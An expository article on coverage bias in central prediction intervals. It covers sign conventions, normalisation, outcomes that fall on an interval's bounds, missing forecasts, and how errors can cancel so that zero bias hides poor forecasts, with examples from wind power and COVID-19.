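# Coverage bias: measuring the calibration of central prediction intervals

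## Prediction intervals, nominal coverage and reliability

A prediction interval consists of a range for a future quantity and the probability that the quantity will fall inside it. Wind power traders use such intervals to plan their sales, and epidemiologists use them to forecast deaths in the coming weeks. Coverage bias measures whether the stated probabilities are accurate. It is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals over some period, minus the stated probability. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contained 74% of the outcomes has a coverage bias of −6 percentage points.

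Suppose that at noon on Monday a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 4 to 11 MW for a wind farm's output 24 hours later. At noon on Tuesday the farm produces 3.2 MW. The forecaster had left a 20% chance that the output would fall outside the interval, so this miss does not show that the forecast was wrong. Pinson, Møller and colleagues (2007) give a similar example in *Evaluation of Nonparametric Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, with a 50% interval of 1 to 1.6 MW and an outcome of 0.9 MW. Nobody can tell from that case alone whether it belongs to the half of cases in which such intervals should miss.

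A single outcome carries a little evidence about whether a forecaster's intervals are reliable. If one forecaster's 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes and another's are too narrow and contain only 60%, a miss is twice as likely from the second (40% against 20%). One miss is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's intervals are too narrow. Over 100 forecasts, the first forecaster is expected to miss 20 times and the second 40, which makes them much easier to tell apart. This is why checks of interval forecasts use a long series of them.

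People nonetheless judge interval forecasts one at a time. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked 248 US residents to rate two geologists' flood forecasts after the flood. One geologist had given a 50% probability that the water would extend 4–7 km from the river, and the other a 90% probability of 2–9 km. Both ranges can come from the same distribution, so the geologists need not have disagreed. Depending on the group of participants, the flood then extended 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, all outside the first range but within the second. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), the 50% forecast averaged 3.17 and the 90% forecast 6.06. A forecaster who expects to be judged this way has a good reason to widen every interval, whatever she believes.

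### From predictive distribution to interval

A prediction interval usually comes from a predictive distribution, which gives probabilities for all possible values of the outcome. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe a simple way to make one for the wind speed two hours ahead. The forecaster takes the latest measured speed as the best guess, looks up the 19 most recent errors of that rule, and combines each error with the guess. This gives 19 equally likely speeds, with any negative values set to zero. More elaborate methods fit a statistical model and derive a smooth curve from it.

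A quantile forecast is the value in this distribution that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability τ. If the quantile forecast for τ = 0.1 is 4 MW, the forecaster sees a 10% chance of output below 4 MW. Two quantile forecasts form the ends of an interval. The probability that the outcome will fall between them is the interval's nominal coverage, c, and the remaining probability is α = 1 − c.

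Nominal coverage alone does not determine the interval. The quantiles for 0.1 and 0.9 enclose 80% of the probability, but so do those for 0.05 and 0.85. A central prediction interval settles the matter by leaving the same probability on each side. If q(τ) stands for the quantile forecast at level τ, the interval is

[q(α/2), q(1 − α/2)].

For nominal coverage of 80%, α is 0.2 and the two levels are 0.1 and 0.9.

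The choice of 80% in the example is a compromise. Pinson and colleagues point out that intervals of 90% or more can be very wide and depend on the far tails of the distribution, which are hard to model. A 50% interval is narrower and more robust, but the outcome is as likely to fall outside it as inside. They cite the statistician Chris Chatfield's advice to use intervals between 75% and 85%, but mostly avoid choosing a single level by forecasting many quantiles at once. For Klim, a 21 MW wind farm in northern Denmark, they produced nine central intervals, from 10% to 90%, for each hour. These form a fan chart when drawn on top of each other in different shades.

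Each of those intervals has a lead time, the time between the forecast and the outcome. At Klim the lead times ran from 1 to 43 hours. The stated probability applies to each hour separately. If a forecaster issues 80% intervals for each of the next 24 hours, the chance that the output stays inside all 24 is well below 80%. It would be about 0.5% if hits and misses in different hours were independent. The real chance is higher because forecast errors in neighbouring hours are similar, but the separate intervals aren't enough to calculate it.

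To check the intervals, an evaluator needs a test period, which is a set of forecasts and outcomes not used to fit the model. A model can fit the noise in its fitting data, and its intervals will then look better on those data than on later data. Empirical coverage is the share of outcomes in the test period that fell inside their intervals. If 812 of 1,000 outcomes fell inside their 80% intervals, empirical coverage is 81.2%.

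A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which estimates a fixed but unknown parameter such as a long-run mean. Suppose a wind farm produced 10 MW on average, with a standard deviation of 3 MW, over 400 past hours with similar predicted wind. If the hours are independent and the outputs normally distributed, an 80% confidence interval for the mean output runs from 9.8 to 10.2 MW, while an 80% prediction interval for the next such hour runs from about 6.2 to 13.8 MW. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards a point but would hardly change the prediction interval, because output varies from hour to hour even when the mean is known precisely. Forecasters can also soon check the prediction interval against the next hour's output, whereas they can never observe the true mean.

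Experts also confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Charts that showed only the uncertainty of an estimate could lead participants to overestimate treatment effects considerably. Participants read the charts more accurately when they also showed how much individual outcomes vary.

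### Central and shortest intervals

The word "central" refers to probability, and the point forecast need not lie in the middle of the interval. Most wind power models fit their point forecasts by least squares, so the point forecast is the mean of the distribution, whereas a central interval is built around the median. When the distribution is symmetric, the mean and median coincide, and the interval extends equally far on both sides of the point forecast.

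Wind power distributions are often asymmetric because output cannot fall below zero or rise above the farm's capacity, and it responds nonlinearly to wind speed. Pinson and colleagues describe the distribution at low predicted output as having a sharp peak near zero and a long thin tail towards higher values. An exponential distribution with a mean of 2 MW is a convenient approximation of this shape. Its quantiles are q(τ) = −2 ln(1 − τ), so its median is 1.39 MW. The 20% central interval lies between the 0.4 and 0.6 quantiles, which are 1.02 and 1.83 MW, so it does not contain the mean.

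So a forecaster can publish a point forecast and an interval that excludes it, and both can be correct. In this distribution, 63.2% of the probability lies below the mean, so a central interval contains the mean only if its nominal coverage is at least 26.4%. The 80% interval contains it, extending 1.8 MW below the mean and 2.6 MW above.

Someone who wants the narrowest possible range might prefer the shortest interval with the required probability. When the density falls steadily from zero, as it does here, the shortest interval starts at zero and the central one does not, as Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, note. The difference in width is substantial:

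| Nominal coverage | Central interval (MW) | Width (MW) | Shortest interval (MW) | Width (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.02 to 1.83 | 0.81 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.58 to 2.77 | 2.20 | 0 to 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0.21 to 4.61 | 4.39 | 0 to 3.22 | 3.22 |

For a symmetric density with a single peak the two kinds of interval are identical.

The central interval is easier to evaluate than the shortest interval, despite its extra width. Its bounds are quantiles at fixed levels, so 10% of outcomes should fall below an 80% interval and 10% above it. With a shortest interval, the split of the remaining 20% depends on the shape of the forecast distribution, so it can change from one forecast to the next.

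A deeper problem with shortest intervals is how to score them. To compare forecasters, an evaluator needs a penalty for each pair of interval and outcome, and a forecaster should expect the lowest penalty when she reports the interval that follows from her own distribution. Many such penalties exist for central intervals, because they exist for quantiles. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that none exists for shortest intervals over several classes of distributions that matter in practice.

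An example from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash shows why. Distribution A spreads 80% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 20% evenly between 2 and 5. Distribution B is the same except that it spreads the 80% between 0 and 2. The shortest 80% interval is 0 to 1 under A and 0 to 2 under B. Mixing a tiny amount of B into A leaves slightly less than 80% of the probability between 0 and 1, so the shortest interval jumps to 0 to 2. The expected penalty for any given report cannot jump, because it is an average over outcomes and changes in proportion to the amount of B in the mixture. If reporting 0 to 1 has a strictly lower expected penalty than reporting 0 to 2 under A, it still does when the amount of B is small enough. A forecaster who believes in the mixture would therefore do better by reporting the wrong interval, 0 to 1.

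Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result well beyond this example. They leave open whether a suitable penalty exists for some classes of distributions with densities that are positive everywhere, such as mixtures of normal distributions, so the case against shortest intervals is strong but incomplete.

Central intervals also remain central after a change of scale. If a forecaster switches from megawatts to the logarithm of megawatts, the bounds of the new central interval are the logarithms of the old bounds. Taking logarithms of the bounds of the shortest interval in the table does not give the shortest interval on the new scale, because the lower bound of zero becomes minus infinity and the interval becomes infinitely long.

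When outcomes are counts, a central interval may not be unique, and its coverage may exceed the nominal level. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a variable that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four ranges satisfy the definition of an 80% central interval: 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3. They contain the outcome with probabilities of 80%, 90%, 90% and 100%. For some other count distributions, no central interval has exactly the nominal coverage, so even a perfect forecaster's intervals will contain too many outcomes. The problem matters for small counts, such as daily sales of a slow-moving product, but fades when counts are large enough to behave like a continuous quantity.

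### Reliability, sharpness and the word "bias"

Reliability, which many authors call calibration, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, use the two words as synonyms and define a forecast as calibrated if the outcome is indistinguishable from a random draw from the predictive distribution. If forecasts of a continuous quantity are calibrated, 80% of outcomes therefore fall inside their 80% central intervals in the long run.

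Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. Gneiting and colleagues describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, so one can measure sharpness before any outcome is known. They recommend making forecast distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can produce narrow intervals by ignoring how often outcomes fall outside them.

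The practice of comparing stated and observed frequencies is older than its use for wind power, and meteorologists and statisticians described it in different terms. Pinson and colleagues trace "reliability" to meteorologists, citing Atger (1999). They write that statisticians called the difference between observed and stated probabilities the "bias" of a probabilistic forecasting method, and cite Granger, White and Kamstra (1989) and Taylor (1999). In their 2007 report on wind power, they connected the two terms by defining a reliable method as one whose probabilistic forecasts are unbiased. They made reliability the first requirement, to be checked before sharpness, and used it to compare two forecasting methods at Klim.

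Coverage bias differs from the bias of a point forecast, which is its average error. A forecaster can be right on average about a wind farm's output and still give intervals that are far too narrow, and so have a negative coverage bias.

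## How coverage bias is calculated and normalised

To calculate coverage bias, an evaluator goes through the test period and marks each outcome 1 if it fell inside its interval and 0 if it fell outside. A near miss and a wide miss both get a 0, because the distance from the interval does not matter. The evaluator then adds up the marks, divides by the number of forecasts N, subtracts the nominal coverage c and multiplies by 100:

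B(c) = 100 × [(I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N) / N − c]

Here Iᵢ is the mark for outcome i, and the result is in percentage points.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Multi-model Combination Approach for Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting*, use this measure to compare models on data from five wind farms. They write it as

R = [n / N − (1 − 2α)] × 100%,

where n is the number of outcomes inside their intervals. Their α is the probability in each tail, half of the α used earlier, so an 80% interval has α = 0.1.

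The test period is the 720 hours of June 2012. Suppose that 590 of the 720 outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals. Empirical coverage is then 590/720 = 81.9%, and coverage bias is +1.9 percentage points. A bias of zero would require 576 outcomes inside the intervals, 14 fewer than in this example.

Each outcome in that test period changes the bias by 0.14 points. In short test periods, each outcome changes it by much more. If a forecaster issues only ten 75% intervals, the results closest to zero are seven hits (−5 points) and eight hits (+5 points), so even a perfect forecaster can't get a bias of zero.

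### Signs and names

Coverage bias is observed minus nominal coverage, so it is negative when too few outcomes fall inside the interval. Lin and colleagues use the same sign, but many others reverse it. Pinson and colleagues calculate the bias of a quantile forecast by subtracting the observed share from the nominal one. In one of their examples, the quantile forecast for τ = 0.6 has a bias of +0.9%, meaning 59.1% of outcomes fell below it. Subtracting the nominal share from the observed one instead gives a quantile bias d(0.6) of −0.9 points.

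Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) also subtract observed coverage from nominal coverage in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of pretrained time-series models, which can forecast series that were not in their training data. Their "centered calibration error" averages this difference over four levels, and a positive value means that too few outcomes fell inside the intervals.

When bias is calculated as the observed share minus the nominal share, a positive quantile bias suggests that the quantile forecasts were too high, while a positive coverage bias suggests that the intervals were too wide.

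Both sign conventions can appear in the same paper. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes a software package that several COVID-19 forecasting projects use. Its appendix defines "coverage deviation" as nominal minus empirical coverage, averaged over levels, but the software's printed output has the opposite sign. In one example, a baseline model's 50% intervals contained 38% of the outcomes for COVID-19 cases, and its 90% intervals contained 73%. The printed deviation is −0.106, but the appendix's formula would give a positive number. The easiest way to determine the sign convention in an unfamiliar paper is to find an example that also reports the coverage itself.

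*Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) uses α for two different quantities. It defines "average coverage error" as empirical coverage minus α, so α must be the nominal coverage. But it also places the interval's bounds at the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles, where α must be the probability of a miss. With α = 0.9 in both formulas, the interval would run from the 0.45 to the 0.55 quantile and contain only 10% of the probability.

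Other measures drop the sign. In *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series*, Shang and Jiménez-Varón (2026) evaluate mortality forecasts for Japan's 47 prefectures using the "coverage probability difference". This is the absolute difference between the observed and nominal shares of outcomes outside the interval. Because every outcome is either inside or outside, it equals the absolute value of coverage bias, written as a decimal. For 80% intervals, it is 0.06 whether coverage was 74% or 86%. Forecasters can therefore use it to rank models by the size of their error, but not to decide whether to widen or narrow the intervals.

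| Name | Source | Sign | Averaged over levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | Lin and colleagues | Observed minus nominal | No |
| Average coverage error | Lipiecki and Uniejewski | Observed minus nominal | No |
| Coverage deviation | Bosse and colleagues | Observed minus nominal in the software's output | Yes |
| Centered calibration error | Adler and colleagues | Nominal minus observed | Yes |
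| Coverage probability difference | Shang and Jiménez-Varón | Absolute value | No |

"Average" has different meanings in these names. In "average coverage error", the average is over outcomes, and each nominal level has its own value. The "average coverage deviation" in *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) is an average of absolute gaps over several levels. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) uses the name "expectation of coverage probability error" for the same kind of average.

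### The range of possible values

Empirical coverage lies between 0% and 100%, so coverage bias, expressed as a fraction, lies between −c and 1 − c, where c is the nominal coverage. For a set of 90% intervals, the bias can range from −90 percentage points, if every outcome falls outside its interval, to +10 points, if every outcome falls inside. The limits are symmetric only for 50% intervals.

These limits make it hard to compare biases at different levels. The last two columns of the table show the long-run bias when outcomes follow a normal distribution and a forecaster gets the mean right but states a standard deviation that is 0.8 or 1.25 times the true value.

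| Nominal coverage | Lowest possible bias | Highest possible bias | Bias if spread is 20% too small | Bias if spread is 25% too large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −50 | +50 | −8.9 | +10.1 |
| 80% | −80 | +20 | −10.5 | +9.1 |
| 90% | −90 | +10 | −8.8 | +6.0 |
| 95% | −95 | +5 | −6.7 | +3.6 |
| 99% | −99 | +1 | −2.9 | +0.9 |

The same mistake by the same forecaster can thus produce a bias of +10.1 points at 50% and +0.9 points at 99%. An evaluator who checks only 99% intervals will hardly notice that they are too wide. The table also shows that, at high levels, intervals that are too narrow produce a larger bias than intervals that are too wide by the same factor, almost twice as large at 95%.

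Two models are therefore easiest to compare at the same nominal level. If an evaluator averages over several levels, the choice of levels affects the result. Adler and colleagues use 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which are symmetric around 50%, so their average can range from −0.5 to +0.5. With the sign convention of coverage bias, an average over 80%, 90% and 95% could range from about −0.88 to +0.12.

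### Percentage points, relative error and miss rates

Suppose 85% of outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 90% intervals. The coverage bias is −5 percentage points, or −5.6% of the nominal coverage. The intervals missed 15% of outcomes instead of 10%, so misses were 50% more common than the forecaster claimed. All three figures are correct, but the error looks much larger relative to the nominal miss rate.

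Castro, Shelley and colleagues (2021), in *How New Mexico Leveraged a COVID-19 Case Forecasting Model*, divide by nominal coverage. They forecast how many hospital beds, intensive care beds and ventilators COVID-19 patients would need up to four weeks ahead, and evaluate 29 forecasts from September to December 2020. To rank the three categories, they calculate a "relative absolute coverage error", which is nominal minus observed coverage, divided by nominal coverage. At a single nominal level this gives the same ranking as percentage points, because every category has the same divisor. The choice matters once an evaluator compares or combines levels, as their state-level results illustrate:

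| Forecast | Nominal coverage | Empirical coverage | Coverage bias (points) | Bias divided by nominal coverage | Change in miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital beds, 1 week ahead | 50% | 22% | −28 | −56% | +56% |
| Hospital beds, 1 week ahead | 90% | 47% | −43 | −48% | +430% |
| Ventilators, 4 weeks ahead | 50% | 39% | −11 | −22% | +22% |
| Ventilators, 4 weeks ahead | 90% | 82% | −8 | −9% | +80% |

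For hospital beds, the 90% intervals look worse than the 50% intervals in percentage points, but slightly better after dividing by nominal coverage. For ventilators, the 50% intervals look worse on both measures, but the 90% intervals look worse when compared by miss rate. The 90% intervals missed 18% of outcomes instead of 10%, so misses were 80% more common than stated.

Dividing by nominal coverage seems the least useful of the three. It makes errors at high levels look smaller, although people usually choose high levels because misses have serious consequences. A hospital that prepares for the upper end of a 90% interval would want to know that demand falls outside the interval almost twice as often as forecast, and the relative miss rate shows this directly.

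The relative miss rate can depend on very few outcomes. With 99% intervals, a reliable forecaster should miss about once in 100 forecasts. A second miss puts the miss rate 100% above its nominal value, but the coverage bias is only −1 percentage point. Percentage points are easier to interpret, since −5 points always means five extra misses per 100 forecasts. Reporting them together with the nominal coverage is enough for most purposes, because a reader can work out both ratios from these two numbers.

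Writers should also use "percentage points" for absolute differences in coverage. Castro and colleagues highlight results "within 5%" of nominal coverage, including 50% intervals for intensive care beds that contained 45% of outcomes. That gap is 5 percentage points, or 10% of the nominal coverage.

Dividing the bias by its standard error instead measures the strength of the evidence that the intervals are unreliable, because the standard error is the typical size of the deviation that chance alone would produce. If outcomes were independent, a bias of −5 points at the 90% level would be 1.7 standard errors from zero with 100 forecasts and 4.5 with 720, even though the bias is the same size. Reporting only this ratio can therefore make a trivial bias over a long test period look worse than a serious one over a short period.

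### Outcomes that equal a bound

If a quantity is continuous, an outcome almost never falls exactly on the end of an interval, so it makes no difference whether the evaluator counts such an outcome as inside. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) states that the interval between two true quantiles has exactly its nominal coverage if the distribution is continuous. Small counts do not meet this condition, nor does the output of wind farms that often produce nothing.

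Suppose a wind farm has zero output in 15% of hours with a certain light wind, and a forecaster knows the distribution of output exactly. The 0.1 quantile is then zero, so the 80% central interval runs from zero to the 0.9 quantile. Even though the forecast is perfect, its coverage is 90% (a bias of +10 points) if the evaluator counts zeros as inside the interval, and 75% (a bias of −5 points) if the evaluator counts them as outside.

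The effect can be even larger with small counts. In the earlier example, a variable takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. A common rule defines the τ quantile as the lowest value at which the cumulative probability reaches τ, which gives an 80% interval of 0 to 2. This interval contains 90% of outcomes if the bounds are included and 40% if they are excluded, so a perfect forecast has a bias of either +10 or −40 percentage points.

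Authors differ on whether the interval includes its bounds. Adler and colleagues, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, and Shang and Jiménez-Varón include them, while Lin and colleagues exclude them by defining the interval's probability with strict inequalities. For quantile forecasts, Pinson and colleagues count only outcomes strictly below the quantile, whereas *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* also counts outcomes equal to it. In the wind example, leaving out outcomes equal to the quantile gives a d(0.1) of −10 points, and counting them gives +5 points.

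This may affect real results. At the Klim wind farm, one of the two methods that Pinson and colleagues tested had too few outcomes below its 5% and 10% quantile forecasts. They explain that quantiles close to zero are hard to predict because the distribution is so skewed at low predicted power. Strict counting would also lower the count whenever the quantile forecast and the output were both zero.

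*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) defines calibration in a way that allows for such ties. The probability of an outcome strictly below the lower bound must be at most α/2, and the probability of an outcome at or below it must be at least α/2. The same condition applies to the upper bound, with "above" in place of "below". Coverage is therefore at most nominal if outcomes equal to a bound are counted as outside the interval, and at least nominal if they are counted as inside. The perfect wind forecast passes, since 80% lies between 75% and 90%.

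Many authors require only that an interval's coverage, including its bounds, is at least the nominal level. An interval from zero to the farm's full capacity would always meet that requirement. It fails under the definition of Allen and colleagues if the farm never reaches full capacity in such light wind, because 85% of outcomes then lie strictly between its bounds.

A practical solution is to calculate coverage twice, with and without outcomes that fall exactly on the bounds. If the two results are nearly the same, those outcomes don't matter. If one result is above the nominal coverage and the other is below it, the coverage figures alone give no reason to call the intervals too wide or too narrow.

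The evaluator can calculate a single figure if the forecaster supplies the full distribution. Bosse and colleagues describe a randomised method for counts, which replaces each outcome with a random number between the forecast probability of a lower count and the forecast probability of that count or lower. (Their printed formula starts from the upper probability, which can give results above 1. It should start from the lower one.) The evaluator can then count an outcome as inside an 80% interval if its random number lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

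In the wind example, a zero gets a random number between 0 and 0.15. Two thirds of the zeros therefore count as below the interval and one third as inside. This puts 5% + 75% = 80% of outcomes inside, so the perfect forecast has a bias of zero. The method needs the forecast probability of zero output, which two quantile forecasts do not provide.

### Missing forecasts

The formula needs both a forecast and an outcome, so N is the number of complete pairs. Pinson and colleagues discard pairs with missing or suspicious values. Discarding a broken sensor's readings is reasonable, but the filter should depend only on the measurements, because discarding measurements that are far from the forecast raises empirical coverage.

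Pinson and colleagues also had fewer forecasts at long lead times. New weather forecasts arrived every six hours and reached 48 hours ahead, while the power forecasts came out every hour. A power forecast could therefore reach 48 hours ahead only when a new weather forecast had just arrived. Five hours later, it could reach only 43 hours ahead. They kept only lead times of 1 to 43 hours, which gave every lead time the same number of pairs.

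Missing forecasts do little harm if they are unrelated to how hard the outcomes were to forecast, but Bosse and colleagues warn that they can distort an evaluation if they are related to performance. If a model's 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes in 660 ordinary hours but only 50% in 60 stormy hours, its coverage over all 720 hours is 77.5% and its bias is −2.5 points. If the model issued no forecasts for the stormy hours, its bias would be zero.

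An evaluator can calculate how much missing forecasts could change the coverage bias. In the example data of Bosse and colleagues, one model made 119 forecasts of COVID-19 deaths while the others made 128. If 107 of its 119 outcomes had fallen inside the 90% intervals, its coverage would be 89.9%, almost exactly nominal. With the nine missing forecasts included, coverage could have been anywhere from 83.6%, if all nine outcomes fell outside their intervals, to 90.6%, if all nine fell inside, so the bias could have been as low as −6.4 points.

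It is better to report the share of missing forecasts separately than to count them as misses, which would confuse a model that gives no interval with one that gives a wrong interval. It is also better to compare two models only on the outcomes that both forecast. Bosse and colleagues do this when they compare models by their scores, and they advise including only models that made at least half of the forecasts, so that any two models are likely to have some in common.

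## What zero coverage bias shows about a forecast

Lin and colleagues write that a coverage bias of zero "refers to the ideal forecast", but statisticians usually mean something much stronger by that term. In Gneiting and colleagues' framework, each outcome is drawn at random from its own probability distribution, and the ideal forecaster issues that distribution every time.

No real forecaster knows nature's distribution, so Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, define an ideal forecast relative to what the forecaster knows. Her forecast is ideal if it equals the distribution of the outcome given her information, which may include data, theories and expertise. For example, if she knows only the predicted wind speed, her ideal forecast for an hour with a predicted speed of 8 m/s is the true distribution of output over all hours with that prediction.

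If the outcome is continuous, a forecast that is ideal in this sense has an expected coverage bias of zero. In hours with a predicted speed of 8 m/s, the output has an 80% chance of falling between the true 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles for those hours. The same is true at 5 and 12 m/s, so the overall chance is 80% whatever the mix of hours. In any one test period, the bias will differ from zero by chance.

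A coverage bias of zero means only that the right share of outcomes fell inside their prediction intervals. This can happen even when the forecasts are far from the true distribution.

### Errors at the two ends of an interval

Coverage bias depends on the quantile biases at the two bounds. Let a(τ) be the share of outcomes below the quantile forecast at level τ, so that d(τ) = a(τ) − τ. The outcomes inside an interval are those below its upper bound but not below its lower bound. Empirical coverage is therefore a(1 − α/2) − a(α/2), and nominal coverage is (1 − α/2) − α/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

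B(c) = d(1 − α/2) − d(α/2).

If no outcome equals the upper bound, coverage bias is exactly the quantile bias at the upper bound minus the quantile bias at the lower bound. It is therefore zero whenever the two quantile biases are equal, however large they are.

For example, suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulate several wrong forecasts of such outcomes, including one with a mean of 0.5 and one with a standard deviation of 2. The 80% intervals contain 74.5% of outcomes if only the mean is wrong, and 99.0% if only the standard deviation is wrong.

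A forecaster who makes both errors can have a bias of zero. If her mean is 0.5 and her standard deviation is 1.123, her 80% interval runs from −0.94 to 1.94 and contains 80.0% of outcomes. But 17.4% of outcomes fall below it and only 2.6% above, instead of 10% on each side. Both quantile forecasts are too high, and d(0.1) and d(0.9) each equal +7.4 points, so their difference is zero.

Checking more nominal levels does not help in this case:

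| Nominal coverage | Stated share on each side | Below the interval | Inside | Above the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | 58.5% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 39.8% | 49.7% | 10.4% |
| 80% | 10% | 17.4% | 80.0% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 8.9% | 90.2% | 0.9% |

Coverage bias is at most 0.3 points at all four levels, although the mean is wrong by half a standard deviation.

The error matters to anyone who relies on one end of the interval. A trader who promises to deliver the lower bound of an 80% interval expects to fall short in 10% of hours. If her forecasts have this error, she will fall short in 17.4% of hours.

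When coverage bias is zero, the miss rates on the two sides of the interval add up to α, so neither can be more than twice its nominal value of α/2. For 80% intervals, up to 20% of outcomes could fall below the lower bound, instead of the nominal 10%. For 99% intervals, the maximum is 1% instead of 0.5%.

An evaluator should therefore report the shares of outcomes below and above the intervals, not just the share inside. In a test period of 720 hours, the example would produce about 125 outcomes below the 80% intervals and 19 above, compared with an expected 72 of each for a reliable forecast. Pinson and colleagues avoid the problem by checking each quantile forecast separately, and they judge a predictive distribution by the biases of all its quantiles.

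### Forecasts with little information

Even if both tails are correct, the forecaster may know nothing about the case at hand. Suppose she looks up the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of a wind farm's output over the past ten years and issues them as her interval for every hour, whatever the weather. If the climate and the farm do not change, 10% of future outcomes will fall below her interval and 10% above it.

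Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast and often use it as a reference that other forecasts should beat. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that the long-run frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast, but few people would call it informative. A climatological forecast is even ideal relative to having no information, under Gneiting and Ranjan's definition.

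Gneiting and colleagues compare the climatological forecaster with a better-informed one, the ideal forecaster, in a simulation. Each time, they draw a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draw the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In weather forecasting, μ would stand for everything the current state of the atmosphere reveals about the outcome. The ideal forecaster knows μ, so her 90% intervals are 3.29 wide. The climatological forecaster knows only that outcomes have mean 0 and variance 2 in the long run, so his are 4.65 wide.

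A third forecaster might know only part of μ. If μ is the sum of two independent numbers, each with variance 0.5, and she knows one of them, her 90% intervals are 4.03 wide. All three forecasters have an expected coverage bias of zero, so the bias doesn't indicate how much each of them knows.

The climatological interval runs from −2.33 to 2.33. It contains the outcome with probability 98% when μ is 0 but only 63% when μ is 2, and in the second case nearly all the misses are above the interval. Its 90% coverage is an average over all values of μ, and someone who knew μ would rarely want to use this interval.

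Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, treats the absence of systematic mistakes and the amount of information as separate properties, and says an accurate forecast needs both. Pinson and colleagues note that forecasters can reduce systematic mistakes, and so improve reliability, by recalibrating their forecasts, but that post-processing cannot improve resolution, the ability to distinguish between situations with different uncertainty.

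Some methods build the right coverage into their intervals. Conformal prediction, for example, uses a model's past errors to set the width of its intervals. Allen and colleagues observe that many conformal methods give every interval the same width, however hard the case is to forecast. If such a method has almost no coverage bias, the adjustment worked, but that is little evidence that the underlying model is good.

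### Errors that cancel between forecasts

The climatological forecaster at least makes no systematic mistake given what he knows. Other forecasters do, and still have almost no bias on average. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example from the meteorologist Hamill, in which a master forecaster gives each task at random to one of three students. All three know μ, but one always states a mean that is 0.5 too high, another states a mean that is 0.5 too low, and the last gets the mean right but states a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. Their 90% intervals should miss 5% of outcomes on each side, and in the long run they give these results:

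| Student's error | Below the interval | Inside | Above the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean too high | 12.6% | 85.8% | 1.6% |
| Mean too low | 1.6% | 85.8% | 12.6% |
| Standard deviation too large | 1.6% | 96.8% | 1.6% |
| All forecasts together | 5.3% | 89.4% | 5.3% |

Every forecast is wrong, but the errors nearly cancel. Gneiting and colleagues show that the quantile bias of all the forecasts together is at most 0.32 percentage points at any level. An evaluator would need an extremely long test period to detect this bias, and checking both tails would not help.

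The cancellation can also be exact. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, construct a forecaster who faces three equally common situations. In a simplified version of their example, the outcome lies between 0 and 3, and the forecaster gives a probability to each third of the range:

| Situation | Stated probabilities for 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 | True probabilities | Central 50% interval | Coverage |
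| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 0.5 to 2 | 35% |
| B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 1 to 2 | 80% |
| C | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 1 to 2.5 | 35% |

Within each third, the stated and true probabilities are both spread evenly. The 50% intervals contain 50% of outcomes on average, with 25% on each side, and the quantile bias is zero at every other level. But a user who trusted each interval to contain the outcome half the time would be badly misled, because the narrow interval contains it 80% of the time and the two wider ones only 35% of the time.

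A forecaster could even produce a bias of zero on purpose, without trying to forecast. In four hours out of five, she gives an interval from zero to the wind farm's full capacity, which always contains the output. In the fifth, she gives a very narrow interval that will almost certainly miss it. Her "80% intervals" then contain 80% of outcomes. If she places half of the narrow intervals too high and half too low, 10% of outcomes fall below her intervals and 10% above, so both tails are correct too.

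### Three kinds of interval calibration

Allen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of calibration for central intervals, which differ in what errors can cancel out. For continuous outcomes and 80% intervals, unconditional calibration requires that 10% of all outcomes fall below their intervals and 10% above. This rules out the shifted forecast with unequal tails, but errors in different forecasts can still cancel out.

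Auto-calibration requires the same 10% on each side for every interval the forecaster issues. When she gives an interval of 4 to 11 MW, the output must fall below 4 MW in 10% of those cases and above 11 MW in another 10%. As *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) explains for full distributions, a user whose only information is an auto-calibrated forecast should use it without correction.

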